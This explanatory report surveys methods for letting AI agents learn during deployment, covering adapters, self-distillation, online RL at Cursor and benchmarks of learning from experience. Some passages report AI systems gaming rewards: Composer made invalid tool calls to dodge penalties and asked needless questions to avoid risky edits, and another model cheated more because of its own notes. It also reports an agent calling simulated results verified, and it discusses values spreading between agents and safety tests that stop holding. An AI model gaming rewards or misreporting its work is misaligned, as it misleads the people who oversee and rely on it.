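The model now indents the new project correctly, but it uses 3 spaces in the old projects, which it used to indent correctly. The calculation of the weight update didn't take the old projects into account. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

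The two tasks are compatible, since w = 2 and u = 2 would satisfy both. Training could reach those values by changing only u. It could also use replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. The error on the old projects would then pull w back towards 2, and u would rise to compensate. But a real model has billions of weights, and developers don't know in advance which ones are safe to change. Replay also takes more compute as the model accumulates experience to rehearse.

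### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. The usual kind, called LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A company could have a separate adapter for each user or project, and could get the original model back by removing it. While the adapter is in place, however, it affects everything the model does, so it can still cause forgetting.

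The best evidence on adapters for agents comes from *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026). They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning anything from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score. Any improvement therefore had to come from earlier tasks in the same environment.

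| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Adapter trained by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Adapter trained by RL | 37.0% |
| Records of successful attempts, in the context | 49.4% |
| Records and a self-distilled adapter | 48.2% |
| Records and an RL adapter | 51.6% |

In-context learning provided most of the benefit. Adding the RL adapter to the records of successful attempts gained only another 2.2 points, which could be chance. The adapter gained 6.3 points under another selection policy that included records of failed attempts as well as successful ones, with an improvement in all 20 task sequences tested.

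The adapter seems to have corrected a bad habit that agents developed when they had records. These agents stopped looking up things they had already learned, which saved time, but they also began to submit database repairs without running a query first. RL restored much of this checking. Knowing when to check is more like a skill than a fact, so this is some evidence that weight updates can teach agents things they don't learn from records. A one-line instruction to test every query might also have worked.

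*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates carried lessons over to later scenarios better than in-context learning did, and with less forgetting. This result depended on training repeatedly on stored attempts. However, the study used only one task, an adversarial one, so the comparison across four environments is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

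Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to find the weights that are safe to change. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. When a new fact arrives, the method gives each slot the score

(slot's share of the new fact's memory use) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

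where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, because it probably does something general, such as handling grammar. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone, much like changing u but not w.

In one experiment, researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested them on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, 71% with an adapter, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

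*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already been trained without them, and again found little forgetting. Being able to add the layers after training would make the method easier to adopt. But both papers tested recall of facts. A skill such as knowing when to check one's work may depend on many weights shared with other abilities, which would make it harder to isolate.

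### Models that produce their own training material

Self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn from its context to train its weights. Suppose a reviewer has rewritten one of the agent's files. In the method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed, a copy of the model that can see the rewritten file acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the file. The student writes its own answer y to the request x, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing the average of

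log( p(y | x) / p(y | x, c) )

where c is the rewritten file. (A variant of this measure worked better in practice.) After training, the student should behave more as if it had seen the file.

Self-distillation causes less forgetting, probably because the teacher behaves much more like the original model than a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations does. With self-distillation, one model learned to answer science questions, choose software tools and reason about medical cases, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost earlier skills as soon as it began a new one. Self-distillation also taught the model about natural disasters that had occurred after its original training. It got 89% of questions about them fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary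 fine-tuning.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model but seven points better on a 14-billion-parameter one, which is encouraging for today's much larger models. However, if a model can't pick up a technique from a demonstration in its context, the copy that acts as its teacher can't either, so self-distillation won't train the model to use that technique.

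Results for agents have been worse. Mirtaheri and colleagues used the self-distillation method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), and the adapter it produced slightly lowered average success when used alone. They suggest that a teacher with extra information has less need to explore, so the student may learn not to explore either, even though it lacks that information.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model on study notes it wrote itself. Their system, SEAL, prompts the model to list the implications of a passage, trains an adapter on the list, and then tests the model on questions about the passage without letting it see the passage. RL rewards the model for writing lists that lead to correct answers. Training on the passage itself raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on the model's lists raised it to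 39.7% before RL and 47.0% after.

SEAL also solved puzzles by choosing how to train itself on a few examples of each. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, but the researchers used only eight puzzles, which they selected because they knew that training could solve them. When SEAL learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL is also slow. Testing each candidate list takes 30–45 seconds, so a round of practice with 50 passages and five lists for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time.

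### Training on the current context

Test-time training changes the weights while the model reads. In the version that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested, attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step that would have helped it predict them:

W_new = W_old − η·g

where g is the average slope of the prediction error over those tokens and η is the learning rate. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the model change. Next to each of them is a similar layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model already knows. Developers also have to prepare the model during its original training by rewarding good predictions after such updates, because without this preparation the updates helped very little in a small demonstration.

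The method let a 3-billion-parameter model predict text at least as well as one with full attention, and 2.7 times faster with 128,000 tokens of context. Over the 4.3 million tokens of the three-week migration, the model would make about 4,300 updates. But the updated layers compress what the model reads, so an agent might pick up the style of a codebase and still forget the exact name of a function. Each new text also starts from the same initial weights, so the experiment tests the method as a substitute for long contexts, not as a way to carry learning from one job to the next.

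In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained the stored keys and values that a model uses as context, leaving its weights unchanged. The model first generates questions and answers about sections of a long document. Training then adjusts a small set of keys and values, called a Cartridge, until the model answers as it would with the section in context. Cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. If the saving were as large for Hy3 preview, the 328 GB it needs for a million tokens of context would shrink to about 8.5 GB.

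Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing a document in an adapter. As the adapter got bigger, accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, but with trained keys and values it fell only to 54.3%.

Making a Cartridge took about 30 minutes on a machine with eight high-end AI chips. An agent working five times as fast as a person would do two and a half hours of human work in that time, so a Cartridge of the code it was editing would be out of date before it was ready. Cartridges would be more useful for material that rarely changes, such as documentation.

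| Method | What goes in | What changes | When | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with RL | Scored attempts | Small added tables | After each round of attempts | Short agent tasks |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Facts or paragraphs | A few memory slots | After each fact or paragraph | Factual questions |
| Self-distillation | Demonstrations or feedback | The model's weights or an adapter | After a batch of examples or attempts | Short questions, tool calls, facts; short agent tasks |
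| SEAL | A passage or puzzle | An adapter | After each passage or puzzle | Facts, eight puzzles |
| Test-time training | The current context | Some layers | Every 1,000 tokens | Mainly text prediction |
| Cartridges | A long document | Stored keys and values | Before use | Questions and translation |

None of these experiments involved a project that would take a person weeks. Even the agent tasks were short. In the code repository, for example, the agent had to finish within 40 steps.

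### Retraining on millions of users' reactions

The clearest commercial success comes from Cursor, which retrains some of its models on live use. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

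0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. What had improved was mainly the model's judgement about when to make one.

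Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the updated model. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the updated agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

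Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

If a new version were released every five hours, an agent would get at most about five updates during a migration that takes it 24 hours. Those updates would reflect what users in general prefer and contain very little about the company's own code.

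### One worker on one project

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, AI researcher Khurram Javed objects to pooled updates because he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. But most users produce only one stream of data, and he says updating a whole model on a single example damages what it had already learned. Cursor avoids this damage by combining data from many users.

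Suppose that users keep 80% of an agent's edits and that an update raises this by a relative 2.28%, to about 82%. By a rough calculation, Cursor would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. One reviewer on a three-week project may judge only a few hundred edits. Detailed comments contain more information than a yes or no, but the training method has to be able to use them.

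The RL method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used can't learn from a single attempt at all. It compares each attempt's reward, r, with the average for the round:

advantage = r − average r

With one attempt, the average equals r, so the advantage is always zero. An agent could make 16 attempts at a small bug in separate copies of the code, but it can't send a client 16 versions of the same email and see which one works best.

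Feedback can also come too late. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but on the migration, a reviewer might reject the overall design on the last day, after about 2,900 steps, without identifying the decision that caused the problem. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Even then, a reviewer may approve a change because they are in a hurry rather than because it is good.

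Privacy is another obstacle to pooled training. If a developer trains a shared model on one company's code, the model might reproduce some of that code for a competitor. Training a separate adapter for each company avoids this, but removing one confidential fact from an adapter could require retraining it without that fact. If the fact is in a notes file instead, someone can delete the line that contains it.

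Separate weights for each customer are also expensive to serve. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each customer's full copy would take up about 2.1 TB. An adapter with 1.6% as many parameters would take up about 33 GB. That is much more practical, but serving adapters efficiently to many users at once still requires special software. Cartridges have an advantage because servers already manage separate keys and values for each user.

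### Sutton's case for continuous learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Javed's co-founder at the startup Oak Lab, thinks agents should learn continuously from their own experience. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual" and that everyone else has the strange view, because they expect expert performance from a system that stops learning when people start using it.

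Sutton's main argument, which he calls the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation. The agent therefore has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Sutton also calls synthetic data a big mistake because a simulated world will always be much simpler than the real one. This criticism applies less to SEAL and Cartridges because their synthetic text restates real documents, but they can't produce information that those documents lack.

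Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most weights barely changed with each new example. In the indentation example, w would have a rate close to zero and u a high one. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and retain those that proved useful, as in continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these methods to an existing model, because the model has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

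The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that agents must adapt to each project, but it doesn't show that they must do so by changing their weights. Javed accepts that agents can adapt partly through context, but argues that weights must also be able to change. His example is people who lose their sense of where their body is and relearn to walk by watching their feet. Relearning takes them two or three years, so the example supports the case for weight updates in a long career much more than in a three-week project.

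### When a tested model keeps changing

Continuous learning would also make it harder to know whether a model is safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that government testers currently examine a fixed model, and their results remain valid until the developer releases an update. If a model learns from its users, the results may not hold even a day later. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that training during use could teach a model to do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, or could restore behaviour that its developer had removed.

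Even a small risk per update adds up. If each update has a probability ε of introducing a serious problem that tests miss, the probability of at least one such problem in n updates is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model updated every five hours would receive about 1,750 updates a year. If each update independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a problem that tests missed, the chance of at least one such problem in a year would be about 83%. The actual rate is unknown, and later updates might remove some problems, but developers would need very reliable tests.

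Developers now usually do safety training last, so no later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that learning after deployment would remove this advantage. An agent might also revise its goals as it reasons about them, or pick up values from other copies through shared memory. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* suggests training models to be honest and to follow firm rules, which might limit this spread. It also proposes using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to look for bad values in updates and stored memories.

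Freezing the weights doesn't avoid the problem completely, because an agent's own notes can also change its behaviour. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated more often because of its notes. But people can read notes, whereas nobody can look at the changes in a model's weights and tell what it has learned.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that the model loses its certification, since every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular file. The paper proposes a form of training that can't alter that file. This would help a company show which model it started from. But if the model behaves differently after learning, the old safety results may not apply, even though the file is the same.

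Retesting every version is more convincing. Cursor already checks each new version of Composer for drops in performance, and it could add safety tests to those checks. Separate adapters would be harder to test because there could be thousands of them, each changing several times a day. A provider would have to automate the tests, and could switch an agent back to the original weights if its adapter failed.

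## Why agents repeat mistakes and discount feedback

An agent can save a correction and still repeat the mistake. Suppose that on day 4 of the Python migration, a reviewer sends back a file because it records times in the server's local time zone, while the company uses UTC. The agent fixes the file, but on day 9 it uses local time again in a different file. At least four explanations fit the log, and they call for different remedies, so the repeated mistake doesn't by itself show that the agent can't learn.

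### Four failures that look alike in a log

| What went wrong | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never noticed the feedback | The comment is in the context, but the agent's reasoning ignores it | Restate the comment just before the agent has to record a time |
| The agent noticed the feedback but didn't believe it | The agent mentions the comment and carries on as before | State the rule in a clean context, without the earlier work |
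| The agent accepted the feedback but later lost it | The agent used UTC for a while and then stopped | Check whether the comment was in the context at the time of the mistake, then put it back |
| The agent knew what to do but couldn't do it | The agent states the rule correctly and gets the conversion wrong | Give the rule and a worked example in a clean context, and see whether the mistake remains |

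The easiest first step is to check the context the model had when it made the mistake. If the comment was missing, the agent had lost it, perhaps through compaction. If the comment was there and restating it fixes the problem, the agent probably hadn't noticed it. If restating it doesn't help but a clean context does, something in the old context outweighed the correction. Failure in a clean context suggests that the agent lacks the ability, though its training could also have led it to disbelieve the rule. Asking the agent which time zone it should use, and why, can help distinguish these two causes.

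Each test needs several runs, because the same agent can act differently in the same situation. An agent that makes a mistake half the time will still avoid it five times in a row by luck about 3% of the time.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small test of whether agents repeat mistakes when they lose feedback. When the researchers hid an error message that an agent had already seen, the agent ran into the same error again in all nine runs, which never happened when the message stayed visible.

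Agents often don't use information that is still available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

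These figures suggest that overlooking evidence is a bigger problem for agents than disbelieving it, but an agent may notice something without mentioning it. The figures also don't show how often agents catch their mistakes, because the sample left out successful runs. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and a Claude model labelled them. No human checked the labels.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) found a similar gap when complete solutions were available in the agents' environment. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. However, some agents may have considered using the solution cheating, which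 would be a good reason to ignore it.

An agent can also update its beliefs too little after an observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) collected 100 cases from simulated household tasks in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just observed. The researchers used questions to measure the agent's belief before and after the observation. On average, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong.

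### Errors that breed errors

Mistakes in a model's context can cause it to make more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed a set of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

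Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy over a long history, and the largest were almost perfect on turn 100 if all earlier answers were correct. But earlier errors still lowered their accuracy. These models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, answered without reasoning first.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an agent's error rate is a when its history is clean, and that it rises to a + b·f when a share f of its earlier steps are wrong. Over a long run, the share of wrong steps settles where f = a + b·f, so

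f = a / (1 − b)

If a is 1%, the agent ends up making errors on 2% of steps when b is 0.5, but on 10% when b is 0.9. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they didn't test any people.

Reasoning seems to solve the problem on this task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether all or none of their earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. An agent working on a migration can't ignore its earlier work so easily, because each new file has to fit the previous ones.

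*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. It gave 11 reasoning models one or two complete but wrong solutions to a problem, with instructions to check these drafts before solving the problem themselves. The following figures are averages across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
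| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, so this failure was already much smaller by GPT-5. Other open-weight models mostly lost 10–20 points. Telling the open-weight models that the draft was wrong didn't generally restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new solutions resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did. A model can therefore agree that an attempt failed and still copy its approach.

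Models may also fail problems they normally find easy when the context contains an error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved problems with and without errors in the context. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.52 when the error came from the model's own previous turn.

These tasks are all much shorter than a migration. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20–48% involved something similar, such as an agent planning badly because of its own earlier mistakes. That estimate depends on their reading of the logs and doesn't cover the newest agents.

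### Feedback Friction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal corrections. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and how to fix it, and the model could try again, up to ten attempts in total. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, and often the full solution, but couldn't reveal the answer. They tested five models, three from the Llama family plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

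Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On AIME, 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback. On GPQA, which consists of hard science questions, the gap was 3–8%. The researchers used another model to classify the errors that Claude still made after ten attempts on four of the nine tasks. It attributed 63–100% of them to resistance to feedback and most of the rest to poor feedback.

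"Resistance" may be the wrong word for many of these errors, because the classification had no separate category for a model that understood the correction but couldn't carry it out. One task required multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16, and no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. Feedback can point out a wrong step in a long multiplication, but the model still has to get every other step right. The researchers found no clear link between a model's confidence in its first answer and its later improvement, which also counts against stubbornness as the explanation. People might level off on these problems too, but the study had no human baseline.

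Later results are better, at least for large models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models flawed responses to improve, with or without external feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. With feedback, then, the large model fixed almost two-thirds of the problems it would otherwise have missed, and the small model fixed just over a third. Even the large model left about one problem in nine unresolved after someone had pointed it out.

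An agent shouldn't accept every correction, though. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) fed agents misleading results through their usual tools, and found these results most dangerous when they kept redirecting an agent until it could no longer recover. Coding agents also tend to obey outdated instruction files. An agent needs to judge which feedback to trust, and training it simply to be more compliant could make it worse at this.

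### Agents locked into early assumptions

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether agents could discover hidden rules through experiments. In one environment, an agent bred alien organisms with three copies of each gene and had to work out how they inherited colour, size and shell shape. The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model.

The best model averaged 14.3 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 for 33 people who had the same tools. The people still missed most of the rules, and the study didn't report how often they, too, persisted with a wrong idea.

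Luo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or routine and doesn't reconsider it. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, kept crossing blue organisms with white ones for dozens of steps and wrote nearly identical notes each time. GLM-4.5's word choices also became more predictable as its runs went on, but this is weak evidence of locking because an agent that had worked out the rules would become more predictable too.

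Giving GLM-4.5 more experiments didn't reliably help. In the breeding environment, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest number tested. In another, its score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150.

This failure is probably less common in newer models, at least in short games. GPT-6 Astra matched the typical person's efficiency in ARC-AGI-3, which it could hardly have done if it had stuck to its first guess about each game's rules. But Continual Learning Bench found rigid beliefs in agents that worked through a series of tasks, so the improvement may not extend to longer work.

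### Mistakes that persist in the code

Clearing the context doesn't remove a mistake that is already in the project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. Each stage added requirements, and the agent had to extend its own earlier code without seeing the previous conversation. One program began as a search tool for Python files and later had to support other languages. An agent that had assumed Python in every part of the program then had much more to rewrite.

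The study measured how far complexity had become concentrated in a few functions. It gave each function a mass of

complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the possible paths through the function. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with complexity 5 and 25 lines each, the masses are 200 and 4 × 25 = 100, so erosion is 67%. This is about the average for the agents' code.

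None of the 15 models completed a whole program correctly. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' projects. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 let the program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240.

People's code also deteriorates, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues sampled the histories of 473 open-source projects and found that erosion had increased in 53%. Average erosion was 34%, half the agents' level, and it typically grew about a fifth as fast per sampled change. This speed comparison is rough because each of the agents' stages added a whole feature, whereas many of the human changes may have been small.

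Newer models weren't consistently better. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. The study doesn't include GPT-6 or the latest Claude models.

The agents received neither the test results nor the quality scores, so these findings don't show that they ignored feedback. A reviewer might have objected to a 240-line function long before the last stage. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* found, across 963 successive changes to real Python projects, that testing changes in isolation overstated agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points because it hid the later effects of earlier mistakes.

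### Fresh contexts, reviewers and logs

Starting again helps if the mistake is in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors on non-reasoning models, but asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. In UltraHorizon, GLM-4.5 made better use of extra steps when the harness cleared a nearly full context and prompted it to reread its notes. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B got worse when it repeatedly revised its answer, but improved when it made independent attempts and took a majority vote.

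A restart also discards useful work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the programming environment partway through long data analyses, which improved results on tasks where agents had been doing badly but worsened them where agents had been doing well. Restarting also won't help if the plan or the request is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the original mistake would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the mistake because it came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.

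They also estimated that a separate reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, but they didn't rerun any with one. Catching a mistake isn't enough to fix it, though. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a suspected problem, usually by retrying or changing the plan, and never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. On the migration, a reviewer should therefore have the agent correct both the file and any note or plan that says to use local time.

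Written lessons make repairs last longer. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) had agents record a lesson after repairing a mistake, then gave them the same tasks again. Of 185 past mistakes from three benchmarks, agents with lessons avoided 18.9% in all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for agents that only retried. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the repair held through the third encounter 67% of the time with lessons and 43% without. Even with lessons, more than four-fifths of the mistakes came back at least once, although the tasks were identical. On the job, lessons would also have to work on unfamiliar tasks, such as applying a lesson about time zones to a file the agent had never seen.

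The wording of a log can also affect whether agents repeat mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail, and attributes this to the exact text of the failed command. Recording which approach failed and why may therefore be safer than pasting in the failed code. A harness can also block recorded mistakes automatically. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already proved wrong. This raised accuracy, but not as far as full use of the feedback would have.

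Another way to protect a model is to filter its old attempts before they enter its context. With a wrong draft in its context, GPT-OSS-20B answered 17% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cheng and colleagues had the model first outline its own strategy and then keep only the useful steps of the draft, it answered 44% correctly, close to the 47% it answered with no draft. Filtering at least doubled the amount of computation.

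They also trained the model to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41% on one set of mathematics problems, but by only two percentage points on another. After this training, the model also made less use of correct drafts.

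## Measuring whether an agent improves with experience

Neither repeated mistakes nor rising scores are enough to tell whether an agent is learning. If an agent on the Python migration gets 40% of files right at the first attempt in week one and 55% in week three, it may have learned how the codebase works, but the later files may also have been easier, or it may have copied from the growing number of finished ones. A high score is even weaker evidence of learning, because a capable model can do well on every file without remembering any of the others. If the files get harder, the agent's scores can stay flat while it improves, just as harder assignments hid the progress of the developers Zhou and Mockus studied.

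### Comparing an agent with itself

Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by running the same agent on the same tasks in two ways. In a stateful run, the agent keeps its experience from earlier tasks. In a stateless run, it starts each task afresh. The agent's gain on task t is

gain_t = stateful score_t − stateless score_t

A difficult task lowers both scores and a better model raises both, so neither produces a gain by itself.

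Some tasks leave more room for improvement than others, so researchers often divide the gain by that room:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25%. Education researchers have used the same formula to compare physics courses. The formula favours agents that start out strong. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 improves by only 0.10, but its normalised gain is 50%.

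Gain also includes the benefit of work saved from earlier tasks, such as a spreadsheet the agent needs for the next one, even if the agent is no better at doing them.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 301 problems in six fields. Each field has a hidden structure that an agent can discover on earlier problems and use on later ones. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

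In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the share of the 15 queries left unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs far fewer queries. After question 20, a migration renames one table and moves current prices to a new column, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

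| Task | What experience can reveal | What changes along the way | Normalised gain of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring (90 scans) | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More channels become active in stages | 24% |
| Software (19 bug reports) | The layout and tests of two Python libraries | The second library replaces the first | 23% |
| Disease studies (20 datasets) | How patients' traits affect survival | Each study codes its data differently | 7% |
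| Database (40 questions) | Table names, units and gaps in the data | A migration halfway through | 25% |
| Poker (120 hands) | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times | 3% |
| Sales forecasting (12 years) | Growth rates by product and city | The visible store and some irrelevant columns | 71% |

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Its average normalised gain was 25.4%, which the table breaks down by task using Asawa and colleagues' published totals. Almost half came from sales forecasting. In that task, each year's data covers only one of three stores, and the stateful agent keeps the earlier data and any programs it wrote. Much of the gain may come from having more data rather than from becoming a better forecaster.

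The software task most resembles the Python migration. The agent has up to 40 steps to fix each bug, and a correct fix earns more points the fewer steps it takes. Experience raised Sonnet 4.6's score by an average of 0.14 points per bug, equivalent to saving about six steps on every fix. Four of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it. Both libraries are public, so their code may already be in the models' training data. An agent would probably have more to learn in a private codebase.

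Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. GPT-5.4's normalised gain was 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with Mem0, which retrieves stored facts, but only 8.6% with ACE, which edits a playbook, and 7.8% with a simple notepad. On the software task, ACE and Mem0 both had higher total scores than the full history, though this could be chance.

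The published margins of error understate the noise in these comparisons, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. GPT-5.4's stateless total on the software task ranged from 8.1 points with Mem0 to 10.0 with ACE, even though the choice of memory system should make fairly little difference when the agent starts every bug afresh. That spread is larger than three of the four gains the researchers were comparing. Some of it may be real, since Mem0 also manages what the agent remembers while working on a single bug.

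When conditions change, an agent has to keep the knowledge that still holds and replace the rest. Asawa and colleagues therefore split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once it has some feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, while Claude Code and systems with the full history tended to adapt better. But the stability figures are based on very few problems. In poker, the opponent changes only four times in 120 hands, and the result of any single hand depends heavily on luck.

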